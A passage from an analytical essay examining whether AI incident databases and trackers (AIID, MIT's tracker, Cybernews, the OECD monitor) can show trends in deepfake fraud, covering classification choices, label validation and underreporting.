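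The natural comparison is the batch for August to October 2025, which has 101 entries. In the post about that batch, Atherton lists 38 of them (38%) under "Deepfakes and the monetization of attention". February's 23% would look like a steep fall in fraud by comparison.

The group of 38 is much wider than impersonation for profit, so treating the two as the same would be a mistake. It includes fake videos of American politicians, AI-generated material around Moldova's elections, and military ID cards that a North Korean hacking group reportedly forged with AI. Eight of the 38 entries also appear in the post's separate list of election and geopolitical operations. Two more concern sextortion (blackmail with sexual images) or clips aimed at minors. Removing those ten leaves 28, and some of those may have nothing to do with money either.

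For the lower bound, the post specifically describes nine of the entries as scams or attempted frauds. They include the central Quantum AI entry and a Teams meeting in which fraudsters reportedly impersonated the chief executive and chief financial officer of the Norwegian bank DNB. The bank recognized the attempt and stopped it. The fraud share for August to October 2025 was therefore probably between 9% and 28%. February's 23% falls inside that range, so the two posts are not enough to tell whether the share rose or fell between the batches.

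The next two batches are easier to compare because Atherton began putting every entry into exactly one group and publishing the totals. The scam group had 22 of the 109 entries (20%) from February to April 2026 and, according to Atherton's August post, 27 of the 148 (18%) from May to July. The two scam groups are close to impersonation for profit, but not identical to it or to each other.

Applying the February rule to the later titles removes some of that difference. In the February to April batch, the scam group loses an entry about AI-generated tourism content that reportedly sent visitors to nonexistent hot springs in Tasmania, because nobody was impersonated. It gains an entry from the sexual abuse group, because somebody reportedly used a fake obscene clip of the Thai actor Khunnapat Pichetworawut in a paid scam. The total stays at 22. A possible 23rd is "Jessica Foster", an apparently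 AI-generated American soldier whose account directed followers to paid adult content.

The May to July batch changes more. Six of its 27 scam entries do not clearly meet the rule:

- Two concern AI images of missing dogs, which scammers in Florida reportedly used to demand payment for veterinary treatment. The AI faked the dog, and the titles do not show that it helped anyone pose as a person.
- Two concern software platforms, KT and 007TG, that scam operations reportedly used. One case involved a trafficked worker in Myanmar, and the other involved networks linked to $75 million in proceeds.
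- One is an investment scam network that reportedly used a tool called Keitaro to hide its activity across 15,500 web domains.
- In the last, fraudsters in Ahmedabad reportedly used deepfakes to change the phone number on a businessman's Aadhaar record, India's national identity system. They may well have been after money, but the title does not establish it.

That leaves 21 clear cases, or 14% of the batch.

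| Batch | Entries | Atherton's nearest group | Clear cases under the February rule | Clear cases dated within the batch's three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 101 | 38, including politics and sextortion | Not counted | Not counted |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 | No total given | 25 (23%) | 15 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 | 22 (20%) | 22 (20%) | 6 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 | 27 (18%) | 21 (14%) | 10 |

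On this count, the number of fraud entries fell slightly after February and their share fell more. Announcing a decline would be as unwise as announcing a rise, though, because the numbers are small and editors' choices strongly affect them. Without the nine scams that Atherton's Balkan searches turned up, the series would run 25, 13 and 21, which looks like a sharp drop followed by a recovery.

The share is also a weak measure because it can fall when editors add more entries of other kinds, even if deepfake fraud is no less common. Between the last two batches, the number of fraud entries hardly changed, while the total grew by 39. Atherton attributes several of the clusters in the larger batch, including autonomous vehicles, older chatbot cases and the political videos from Kosovo, partly to what was researched and processed in those months.

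The raw number has the opposite weakness, since it tends to rise when the archive adds entries faster. On 19 September 2026 the newest entry on the AI Incident Database's home page was Incident 1697, 79 past the end of the previous batch. By late November the IDs had reached at least 1830, more than 200 past the end of that batch in about four months, compared with 148 in the three months to July. If the mix of entries stayed the same, a batch of 200 would contain many more scams than a batch of 108, even if fraudsters had not changed their habits.

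The final column of the table avoids some of these problems by leaving out old cases, but it tends to undercount the most recent months because editors keep adding scams after a batch has closed. By the end of July 2026 they had added six more clear cases dated between November 2025 and January 2026, which raised the total for those months from 15 to 21. They had also added ten for August to October 2025 since that batch ended. A count made a year later could therefore reverse the order.

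Of all the clear cases in the three later batches, 21 have incident dates from November to January, seven from February to April and ten from May to July. Some of the drop after January is probably due to delay, and some may be because Atherton spent time on older Balkan cases in the spring. The incident dates provide no more evidence of a rise than the batch totals do.

Deepfake fraud may still have been growing. A change in what editors looked for could easily hide a real increase, and an entry about one phone call counts as much as an entry about thousands of victims. The figures are too unstable to show a trend over four batches. A longer series would need one set of categories for the whole archive. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes an attempt to provide that by using language models to sort the entries.

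## Where does the "11 of the past 12 months" figure come from?

The figure comes from Simon Mylius, an engineer who told The Guardian that "frauds, scams and targeted manipulation" had been the largest category of incidents in 11 of the past 12 months. The February roundup does not rank types of incident by month. Mylius developed and leads the MIT AI Incident Tracker, according to MIT FutureTech's *Simon Mylius*. The category is one of the tracker's and includes much more than deepfake fraud. It can also be the largest category without containing most of the incidents.

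The tracker takes its incidents from the AIID. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* puts their number at 1,600. The tracker is therefore not an independent check on the amount of fraud, since any scam missing from the AIID is also missing from the tracker. The tracker adds a single set of labels, which the roundups lack.

### How a language model labels the incidents

In early 2025 Mylius was a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Human labelling had not kept up with the archive's growth, and Mylius wanted a way of classifying incidents that could. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that passes the raw reports on each incident to a language model, which processes them in two steps.

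The model first summarises the incident and identifies the harms. It then picks one of seven risk domains, such as "Malicious Actors & Misuse", and a subdomain. The domains and subdomains come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that combines many earlier classifications of AI risks. The model also adds three causal labels, which record whether a human or an AI was the main cause, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after the system's release.

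In the second step, the model rates the severity of each type of harm. It receives only a structured list of harms, because Mylius found that commentary in the original reports contributed to mistakes. The scale runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*. The ratings originally covered ten types of harm, including financial loss, and now cover 13. They do not affect a ranking by number of incidents.

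The model writes a short justification for every label, which users can look up. Mylius called the tool a proof of concept and asked readers to treat any trends as illustrative. Spot checks had suggested that the model's severity rating might differ from a human's by one or two points in roughly 20% of incidents.

### What the fraud category includes

Mylius's phrase is nearly identical to the name of subdomain 4.3, "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation". The AI Incident Database's published definition covers people who use AI to gain a personal advantage over others. Its examples include impersonating someone for money, as well as blackmail, plagiarism in research or education, and the creation of "humiliating or sexual imagery".

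The category is therefore wider than deepfake fraud. It would include phishing emails written by a chatbot, which involve no deepfake. It also isn't limited to attempts to get money, so a student who hands in a chatbot's essay and a teenager who makes fake nude pictures of classmates could both fall into the same category as the Elon Musk investment scams.

The sexual images matter most because the AIID has so many of them. The February batch has 25 clear cases of impersonation for profit and 13 of synthetic sexual imagery. If the model put all 38 in subdomain 4.3, they would make up 35% of the 108 entries, and about a third of them would have nothing to do with fraud.

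The model may not have put them all there. Subdomain 1.2, "Exposure to toxic content", includes child sexual abuse material and pornography, so a case of fake nudes at a school fits both definitions. MIT explained in its June 2026 update that the model has to choose one. A small change in the model's instructions could therefore move a group of similar cases from one category to the other. MIT has suggested scoring how relevant every category is to each incident, which would avoid the problem.

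Political deepfakes are easier to separate from fraud, because subdomain 4.1 covers disinformation and influence at scale. A fake video of a prime minister withdrawing from an election would normally go in 4.1, while a fake video of the same prime minister recommending an investment would go under fraud.

Mylius's figure covers all of subdomain 4.3. The tracker also records the purpose of each AI system, and the most common is deepfake video generation, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. A user could get closer to deepfake fraud by selecting only the entries in the subdomain that involve deepfake video and have a rating for financial loss. That would remove most of the sexual imagery and plagiarism, although it might also remove attempted scams with no known victim.

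### What "largest" means

The largest category is the one with more incidents than any other, even if it has fewer than half of the total. The taxonomy's current version has 24 subdomains, and by one count the AIID has roughly 29 incidents for each month of 2025. In such a month, a subdomain could in principle lead with three incidents if no other had more than two.

Which category leads also depends on where the boundaries are. The AIID's page on the MIT taxonomy has totals for an earlier stage of the project, when the tool had labelled 988 incidents:

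| | Malicious actors and misuse | AI system safety, failures and limitations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole domain | 283 | 261 |
| Largest subdomain | 193 (fraud, scams and targeted manipulation) | 253 (lack of capability or robustness) |

The malicious actors domain leads by 22 incidents when whole domains are compared. When the same incidents are counted by subdomain, fraud is 60 behind "lack of capability or robustness", the label for systems that do not work reliably. The order changes because the malicious actors domain is divided into fraud (193), disinformation and surveillance (84) and cyberattacks and weapons (6), while nearly all incidents in the other domain fall under "lack of capability". If that subdomain were split into two equal halves, such as one for vehicles and one for everything else, fraud would lead.

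Fraud later overtook system failures. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, a later overview, lists 329 incidents under subdomain 4.3, which covers fraud. That is about 27% of the total, compared with 22% for the whole system failures domain. Malicious actors, the domain that includes fraud, accounted for 57% of the incidents from 2025. If fraud made up the same share of that domain in 2025 as it did across all years, it accounted for about 44% of the year's incidents.

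That estimate makes Mylius's claim easy to believe. A category with 44% of a year's incidents would lead in most months, since the six domains other than malicious actors had only 43% combined. By the same estimate, though, fraud made up less than half of the AI incidents in the database that year.

### Leading is not the same as growing

The 11 months are not evidence of a rise, because a category can lead every month for a year while it shrinks. Separate data from the tracker do show a rise in the fraud subdomain's share of incidents, which grew every year from 2021 to 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, while the share for lack of capability or robustness fell. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), a TIME article that used the same tool, found that reports of malicious use had risen eightfold since 2022.

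This series covers a longer period than the four roundups and uses the same categories throughout. It is the best evidence that fraud takes up more of the archive than it did a few years ago. But the two trends in share are not separate findings, because a rise in one category's share lowers the combined share of the others. Some of the rise may also come from sexual deepfakes, which the subdomain includes and which became much easier to make over the same years.

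A rise in recorded cases can also come from more reporting. Atherton told Booth that the growth in AI incidents partly reflected closer media attention to the technology. Mylius also takes this problem seriously, and co-wrote *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), which judged the trend in deepfake scams "unclassifiable" on public evidence.

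### Which months does the figure cover?

The Guardian published Mylius's figure on 6 February 2026, so the 12 months probably ran from February 2025 to January 2026. Mylius describes the tool without specifying whether it dates incidents by the month they happened or the month editors added them to the AIID.

The monthly figure is much more likely to use the incident date than the date added. The timeline in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* begins in 2015, but the AIID did not start collecting incidents until 2018, so a chart that used the date added could not go back that far. This is an inference from the yearly charts, though, and Mylius could have used a different date for the monthly figure.

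If the months follow the incident date, the counts for the most recent ones were far from complete. January 2026 had only 13 entries at the end of the month, so two or three late additions could put another category in the lead or strengthen fraud's position.

Using the incident date prevents a search for old cases, such as Atherton's search in the Balkans, from creating a false surge. It helps little with frauds that run for months, like the Swedish one, because each has only one date.

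### Did anyone check the labels?

When Mylius spoke to The Guardian, nobody had published a systematic test of the tracker's labels. Less than three weeks earlier, Booth had written that the approach had "yet to be fully validated". MIT published a pilot study on 30 June 2026, almost five months after the figure appeared in the press.

The researchers chose ten incidents from the AIID, one from each of the seven risk domains and a second from each of the three most common, which were discrimination, malicious actors and system failures. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the raw reports separately and labelled each incident, using the same instructions as the model and no outside information. They then discussed their disagreements and settled on a consensus label.

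Eight language models labelled the same incidents. One was Claude Sonnet 4, which the tracker was using at the time, and the others included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.2 and Kimi K2.5. The researchers compared each model's answers with the consensus. They used how often the two humans had agreed before they talked as the benchmark.

For domains, subdomains and causal labels, the researchers measured agreement as the percentage of exact matches. Severity and legal risk are ranked from low to high, so for those they also used quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The two humans scored only 0.31 on severity, which counts as "fair", and 0.56 on the EU AI Act's risk levels, which counts as "moderate".

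| Labels | Judgements compared | Models' agreement with the consensus, under the original instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | 100 | Several models matched or beat the human baseline |
| Causes | 30 | Every model beat it comfortably |
| Domain | 10 | Most were close to it, and one was clearly above |
| Subdomain | 10 | Near it, with some models about one incident short |
| EU AI Act risk level | 10 | Four of the eight did worse than chance |

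The subdomain result is the one relevant to Mylius's figure. The models that fell short of the human baseline did so by about ten percentage points, the equivalent of one answer in a test of ten incidents. The researchers did not consider the gap meaningful. For the same reason, matching the baseline on ten incidents does not show that a model would match it on a thousand.

The baseline is also easier to reach than it sounds. If the two reviewers chose the same subdomain for seven of ten incidents and settled each of the other three by adopting one reviewer's answer, each reviewer would match the final consensus on an average of 8.5 incidents. A model that matched it on seven would equal the "human baseline" but match the consensus less often than the average reviewer.

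The pilot offers very little evidence about fraud in particular. By design, only two of the ten incidents came from the malicious-actors domain, and subdomain 4.3 is just one part of that domain. Two cases cannot show whether a model consistently separates scams from political disinformation, or whether it classifies sexual deepfakes as fraud or as toxic content. Testing Mylius's figure would require dozens of incidents near the boundaries between these categories.

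To improve the weakest result, the researchers also asked Opus 4.6 to read the models' reasoning about the EU risk levels and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on every set of labels, including subdomains. But the researchers developed and tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents, so the improvement may be smaller on other cases. They plan to set aside some human-reviewed incidents for later checks.

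A model can also give the same incident different labels. Each model labelled every incident three times. Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, giving the same answer 94% of the time on average, compared with 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

MIT plans to run a larger study and relabel the whole archive with a newly chosen model and revised instructions. The relabelling could change which category led in a close month of 2025, even if editors leave the underlying entries unchanged. It probably would not reverse the general pattern, because if fraud did account for around 44% of the year's incidents, correcting a modest number of wrong labels would be unlikely to remove its lead over the year.

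### Cybernews's count of the 2025 incidents

The cybersecurity news site Cybernews also counted the AIID's incidents for 2025, using its own categories. Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT's presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* reports that of 346 incidents, 179 (52%) involved deepfakes and 132 (38%) involved fraud. Both groups include the 107 incidents in which the fraud used a deepfake.

The 107 deepfake frauds make up 81% of the 132 fraud cases, the figure used in headlines. They are also 60% of the deepfake incidents and 31% of all incidents. The remaining 72 deepfake incidents did not count as fraud, and the other 25 frauds used AI in some other way.

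Little is public about how Cybernews decided what belonged in each group. TechRound reports that Cybernews examined every entry and sorted them by type, but does not define the types or say whether more than one person checked the results. Voice&Data describes the deepfake group as impersonation by synthetic voice, video or image, while TechRound mentions fake audio, video or images, which could include an invented scene with no real person in it.

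An earlier count shows how much the definition of a deepfake can matter. *When AI goes wrong*, published by The National in July 2025, found 190 deepfake incidents in the database since 2014, or 17.2% of the total. By its count, deepfakes made up almost a third of incidents in each year since the start of 2023. Cybernews found nearly as many deepfake incidents in 2025 alone, more than half of that year's total. Some of the difference is because deepfake cases increased and The National's count stopped halfway through the year, but Cybernews probably also used a wider definition. In the MIT tracker, systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents, which is close to Cybernews's share if all of them count as deepfakes.

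It is also unclear which incidents count toward 2025. The two accounts describe them as "recorded" or "logged" during the year, which could refer to either the date of the incident or the date it was added to the database. If Cybernews used the incident date, the same count would be higher today because editors have kept adding cases from 2025.

Still, the Cybernews count helps interpret Mylius's figure because it separates fraud from the rest of subdomain 4.3. The estimated share is 44% for the subdomain, compared with 38% for fraud of any kind and 31% for deepfake fraud. These numbers come from different classifiers at different times, so the gaps between them are rough, but the narrower categories have smaller shares, as expected. At 31%, deepfake fraud alone would probably have been the largest category over the whole year. It is less clear whether it would have led in 11 separate months.

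The 81% needs more caution than the other percentages. Compare the Cloud's *81% of AI Fraud Cases in 2025 Relied on Deepfakes* names the database in its first sentence, but its headline and list of findings present the number as a share of all AI fraud that year. Cybernews could only count the cases in the AIID, which includes a fraud only if a source identifies the use of AI. That is easy with a fake video of Elon Musk, but a scam email written by a chatbot looks like any other well-written email. Security analysts examined the Australian welfare phishing campaign, but they examine few such emails. Frauds that use AI without a deepfake are therefore probably much more common than 25 cases in a year suggest, and the true share that relies on deepfakes is probably well below 81%.

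## What can a database of reports show about how common deepfake fraud is?

The AIID can prove that deepfake fraud happens and provide a minimum number of cases. It cannot show how common the fraud is, because nobody knows what share of real cases becomes entries or whether that share changes from year to year. A case can be missed at several points between the scammer's first message and the database entry, and some kinds of scam are missed far more often than others.

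### How most cases disappear

Mylius, the source of the "11 of the past 12 months" figure, helped to write *A simple classification of AI incident trajectories* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes the route into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters. Somebody has to notice the harm and recognise that AI played a part in it. A record of the harm has to exist, survive and reach someone who will report it, usually a journalist. Then the database has to pick up the report, and its editors have to judge that it is in scope.

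The chance that a real case passes all six filters is its inclusion probability. On average, then:

entries = real cases × inclusion probability

The inclusion probability is the product of the six pass rates, each measured among the cases that passed the previous filter. Mengesha and colleagues do not give values for these rates, so the figures in this table are invented to show how the arithmetic works.

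| Filter | Share that passes | Cases remaining, from 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices the fraud | 80% | 8,000 |
| Somebody recognises the use of AI | 50% | 4,000 |
| A record exists and survives | 50% | 2,000 |
| The case reaches the press or another public source | 12.5% | 250 |
| The database picks up the report | 10% | 25 |
| Editors judge it to be in scope | 80% | 20 |

None of the filters here looks extremely strict, but together they reduce 10,000 frauds to 20 entries, an inclusion probability of 0.002.

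Suppose that another 10,000 frauds happen the following year, but the database's editors search harder and pick up 12.5% of the published cases instead of 10%. The database gains 25 entries instead of 20, and a chart shows deepfake fraud rising by 25% although the number of frauds has not changed. If fraud instead doubles to 20,000 cases, but journalists lose interest in the fake Elon Musk story and cover 6.25% of the recorded cases instead of 12.5%, the database gains 20 entries again and the chart stays flat.

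Atherton's searches in the Balkans and Kosovo were real examples of editors searching harder. The best evidence that a flat count can hide a rise comes from self-driving cars, because the US road safety regulator requires companies to report certain crashes. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 relevant incidents in the regulator's data for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. When they used a language model to search the AIID for the same kind of incident, they found four in each year, so the AIID showed no change while the official count nearly doubled. Those four were equivalent to about 0.7% of the reported incidents in 2024 and 0.4% in 2025. The regulator's data can include several reports of one crash, and most of the crashes only damaged property, which helps explain why so few made the news.

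Ranking technologies by their number of entries has the same weakness. Booth found that since 2023 the AIID's incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered those linked to autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined. But autonomous vehicles have about a thousand reportable crashes a year in the United States alone, so the number of entries shows very little about which technology goes wrong most often.

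The February batch has 25 clear cases of fraud and 15 of political misinformation, but this comparison also depends on how likely each kind of incident is to enter the database, which is unknown. The database probably misses a larger share of fraud, because a political deepfake has to circulate in public to have any effect, whereas a scammer can work entirely in a private chat or phone call. Fraud's real lead may well be larger than the count suggests, although nobody can say by how much.

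Trends are easier to defend than totals. If an incident has the same chance of entering the database in both years, dividing one year's entries by the other's gives the right ratio, even though neither total is right. Mengesha and colleagues prefer to estimate trends for this reason, but they accept that the chance often changes because of viral stories, new reporting rules or an expansion of the database. Small numbers also make trends harder to estimate. If a database gains 20 entries a year on average and they arrive independently, the yearly count will vary between 12 and 29 in about 95% of years by chance alone.

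### Which scams get through

The probabilities of passing each of the six filters multiply, so a mild disadvantage at each one becomes a large disadvantage overall. If one kind of scam is half as likely as another to pass each filter, it is 1/64 as likely to become an entry.

According to Mengesha and colleagues, the cases most likely to be recorded are sudden, dramatic and new, obviously involve AI, and affect well-resourced English speakers who are willing to talk. The cases least likely to be recorded develop slowly, are hard to attribute, and affect poor or remote people whose losses leave little institutional record. Deepfake fraud includes cases of both kinds.

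Scams that use a famous face are especially likely to reach the database. The advertisement is public, so a reporter can write about it without finding a victim. The celebrity has a motive to disown it and usually has staff to help, and few people will doubt that the endorsement is fake. *From Incidents to Insights* identified 44 attempted or successful scams in a March 2025 copy of the AIID. The study discusses them among incidents with no known developer or deployer, so 44 may not be the total for the archive. Almost all used deepfakes, and many of those imitated prominent people. One case was newsworthy because a French interior decorator reportedly divorced her husband and sent $850,000 to a fake Brad Pitt. Celebrity advertisements dominate the February fraud entries, but they probably make up a smaller share of all deepfake fraud.

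Large losses are over-reported for the same reason, since a lost retirement fund is a better story than a lost week's wages. The database sometimes includes small cases, such as that of the playschool owner in Indore, but an average loss calculated from its entries would almost certainly be too high.

Many victims never report the fraud to the authorities. Mengesha and colleagues cite research, quoted by the US Federal Trade Commission, suggesting that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints in North America. The research used surveys from 2005 to 2017, before deepfake scams were common. Shame probably stops some victims from reporting, and it may be worst in romance scams, where the victim has to admit to having loved somebody who did not exist. Others may think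 the sum is too small to report or cannot be recovered.

Some victims report the fraud without realizing that AI was involved. Someone who hears what sounds like their son's voice on the telephone may later conclude that the caller was a good mimic, or that they mistook the voice because they were panicking. If voice clones improve and fewer people suspect them, the number of database entries could fall while the number of frauds rises.

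Even sources that identify the use of AI rarely name the tool. Atherton told Booth that Meta is implicated when scams circulate on Facebook or Instagram, while the software used to make them goes unreported. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged the AIID with two other archives and sorted the incidents by type of risk. It found no named organisation that had provided or deployed the AI system in 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents of malicious use (45%).

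The database's coverage also depends on language and geography. The reports in the March 2025 copy came almost exclusively from English-language media, according to *From Incidents to Insights*. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) used a copy from May 2024 and found that The Guardian was the most common source, with 143 reports, followed by The Verge and The New York Times. All the leading outlets they listed were British or American.

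This bias has probably eased since then. The February batch includes scams from Sweden, Turkey, Thailand and Greece, and Mengesha and colleagues report that some contributors told the AIID they used language models and Google Translate to cover foreign news. The wider coverage improves the archive but makes comparisons over time harder, because foreign scams that editors would have missed in 2023 now become entries and look the same as new fraud on a chart.

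The archive also depends on what a small number of people read. Four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the May 2024 copy, and Atherton alone had submitted 149 (23%). The group has since grown, and by 2026, 123 named contributors accounted for 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions the AIID had received, with the rest anonymous. According to the same correspondence, most contributors submit stories they happen to come across, though some set up keyword alerts or search actively. The number of recorded scams could therefore change just because one prolific contributor switched newspapers or took a long break.

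### Frauds wrongly blamed on AI

All of these filters remove real cases. The opposite error adds cases in which there was no AI at all, and it calls for another term in the equation:

entries = (real cases × inclusion probability) + false entries

Genuine material is sometimes mistaken for AI output. In one entry that Atherton listed in August 2026, the chatbot Grok reportedly classified an authentic video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, as a deepfake. In fraud, the main risk of this mistake is with unrecorded phone calls. Victims may also find it less embarrassing to have lost money to a perfect voice clone than to an ordinary liar, and headline writers may prefer stories about clones.

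Even a low error rate can matter, because ordinary scams are so numerous. To extend the invented example, suppose there are also 100,000 phone scams that don't use AI, and one in every 10,000 of these phone scams becomes an AIID entry because somebody wrongly blamed AI. That adds ten false entries to the 20 true ones, so a third of the entries are false.

Mengesha and colleagues think so many incidents go unreported that a database can overcount some and still give a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. This is convincing for deepfake fraud as a whole, since most of the entries concern fake videos of well-known people. It is less convincing for voice cloning alone, because there are few entries and the evidence of AI is usually the victim's impression.

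### What editors and researchers say about frequency

Atherton acknowledged two of these limits in TIME on 19 January 2026, two weeks before the February roundup: journalists cover only some of the incidents that happen, and only some of that coverage reaches the AIID. Atherton told Booth that all the reporting in the world was "a fraction of the lived realities of everybody experiencing AI harms", but still considered news one of the best public sources available.

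Atherton warned in August 2026 that clusters of entries do not show how often something happens. That warning applies to the 27 entries under scams and impersonation as much as to the political videos from Kosovo.

Researchers who use the archive say much the same, and some have chosen their questions accordingly. *From Incidents to Insights* treats the data as a record of what gets reported more than of what happens. It avoids claims about AI incidents in general and examines how people respond once an incident is public. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, most of which involve deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the archive but 29% of the incidents with a recorded response. With nobody to hold responsible, the responses came from victims, campaigners and legislators. This comparison covers only cases that made the news, but it doesn't depend on knowing how many did not.

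Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, set out to measure the "prevalence" of harms from generative AI, using 499 incidents from the AIID and a similar archive called AIAAIC. They found that malicious use was a common cause and that most incidents harmed people who had not used the AI system themselves. Both findings fit deepfake fraud well. But they also warn that their data are probably not representative in scope or frequency, and that reporting bias may disguise how common the harms are. When a report did not make clear whether anyone was harmed, they coded the worst plausible outcome. Their percentages are therefore best read as shares of published stories, and some of the harm they count is assumed.

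The number of incidents found can depend heavily on which database is searched. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,331 incidents involving children: 47 from the AIID, 141 from AIAAIC and 1,143 from a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They removed duplicates, so the AIID may hold some of the incidents credited to other sources. Even so, searching only the AIID would have given a very different idea of the problem's size.

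### Does the OECD's automated monitor escape these limits?

The OECD's monitor collects incidents automatically. At the time of Mengesha and colleagues' comparison, it held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards", which are events that could plausibly lead to harm but have not yet done so. The AIID held 1,460 incidents.

According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor uses Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor takes the groups that carry an AI-related tag. A small language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The software then classifies each article in a group, and if most of them receive a different label from the event's, the event takes that label. Another model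 writes a title and summary, and compares the event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor to see whether they belong together.

The software makes the database much less dependent on a few volunteers. It can process far more text than any editor could read, and its coverage does not shift when an editor takes a temporary interest in one country. This improves the later filters in the funnel.

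The OECD's monitor still relies on published news, so it misses cases where the victim tells nobody. It includes only stories tagged as involving AI, so it also misses deepfake scams that the press covers as ordinary fraud. The OECD acknowledges that the monitor captures only a subset of incidents, and it does not verify the articles.

Automation also introduces errors. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to appear as a separate event. This is a particular problem for deepfake investment fraud, because a campaign can run for a year, with a police warning in one month and an arrest in another. The monitor may split such a campaign into several entries, whereas the AIID tends to record it as one. Mengesha and colleagues also found that the monitor includes articles about general patterns, so a feature on the spread of deepfake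 scams could become an incident even if it reports no new scam.

Some of the difference in size disappears once the records are filtered. Allmendinger and colleagues kept only the monitor's records that involved actual harm and a real role for AI, then merged duplicates, including those already in the AIID or AIAAIC. By September 2026 this left 6,129 incidents that came only from the OECD, fewer than the 9,218 in the earlier comparison, even though the monitor had kept growing. The AIID and AIAAIC together supplied another 2,872. Li and colleagues had left the monitor out of their study because no person reviews its entries and its definition of an incident is broader.

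The probability that the monitor includes an event isn't constant either. In November 2024 the OECD replaced its older machine-learning methods with language models, and it has been relabelling earlier events to match. Until that work is complete, a rise in the monitor's counts that begins around the end of 2024 could come from the change in software.

Agreement between the two databases does not confirm that a harm has become more common, because they draw on much of the same journalism. Mengesha and colleagues searched both for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The AIID had two matches in 2024 and 17 in 2025, and the OECD's monitor had eight and 55. Both counts rose about seven- or eightfold, but a surge of press interest would raise both whatever happened to the underlying harm.

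### Estimating the missing cases

The simplest way to correct for underreporting is to divide the number of reported cases by the share of cases that people report. If 4.8% of fraud victims complain, there are about 20 victims for every complaint. Mengesha and colleagues applied this method to US complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud, a type the FBI associates with synthetic media, and estimated that there were roughly 1.24 million victims in 2025.

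They recognise that this figure needs a lot of caution. They could not tell how many of the complaints involved a deepfake. The reporting rate is old and covers all consumer fraud. People who lose their savings are probably more likely to complain than people who lose $30 on a useless cream, so multiplying by 20 probably overestimates the number of investment fraud victims.

Another approach is to divide the harm by the number of opportunities for it to happen, which gives an exposure-adjusted rate. For example, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that self-driving cars drove about 57 million miles in the United States in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Reported incidents nearly doubled, but the rate fell from about 9.4 per million miles to 5.4.

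They asked how many of the US residents exposed to a deepfake investment scam lose money each year. A language model searched the AIID and found 13 matching incidents in 2024 and 21 in 2025. They had compared the model's judgements with human readers' on two other topics, but not on scams. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud had also risen, so they concluded, with low confidence, that the harm was increasing.

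The exposure figure was the greater problem because there is no public total of how many people saw fraudulent advertisements, though platforms may know. Mengesha and colleagues instead used security companies' statistics on such things as face-swap attacks and fraud attempts against call centres. These suggested that attempts were growing at least as fast as successful scams, but they were too indirect to settle the question, so the researchers labelled the trend "unclassifiable". Their best guess was that exposure was growing faster than harm, which would mean that a smaller share of the people who encounter these scams now fall for them, even as the total number of victims rises.

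An exposure-adjusted rate would therefore help someone judge whether public warnings work. Calculating it would still require a good count of victims, because that count is the numerator.

Epidemiologists have another method, called capture-recapture, which uses the overlap between two incomplete lists. Mengesha and colleagues cite it as a way of coping with incomplete reporting, but do not apply it to scams. Suppose that one database lists 100 deepfake scams from a given year, a second lists 80, and 20 appear in both. The first database caught 20 of the second's 80, or a quarter. If it also caught a quarter of all scams, its 100 entries imply a total of 400:

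estimated total = (entries in first list × entries in second list) ÷ entries in both

The method assumes that appearing on one list does not make a case more likely to appear on the other, and that every case has a similar chance of being found. Neither assumption is true of news-based archives. A deepfake of Elon Musk that makes headlines worldwide will probably appear on both lists, while a cloned voice on a private call will probably appear on neither. Lists that share sources also overlap more, which makes the estimate too low. If 40 scams were on both lists instead of 20, the estimated total would drop from 400 to 200.

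Matching errors push the estimate the other way. If a researcher recognises only ten of the 20 shared scams, the estimate doubles to 800. To match records, Allmendinger and colleagues joined those that cited the same article, then grouped others with similar wording and dates within 45 days of each other, and had a language model decide which described the same event. They told the model to keep records apart when it was unsure, because a wrong merger erases an incident. That is sensible for building a dataset, but in a capture-recapture estimate it would tend to exaggerate the total, especially for long-running scams that two archives date months apart.

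Even with perfect matching, comparing the AIID with the OECD's monitor would at best estimate how many deepfake scams reach the news. Estimating how many happen would require a list that does not depend on journalists, such as bank fraud reports or police files that reliably record whether AI was involved. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to its monitor, which would help a little.

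Compulsory reporting by AI companies would probably help less. It works for self-driving cars because the operators are known and answer to a regulator. In a deepfake scam, the operator is a criminal, and the company whose tool or platform the criminal used has little reason to disclose it. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 1,901 incidents involving companies registered with the US securities regulator and found that the companies had reported only 33 (1.7%) in their filings.

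### What the entries do establish

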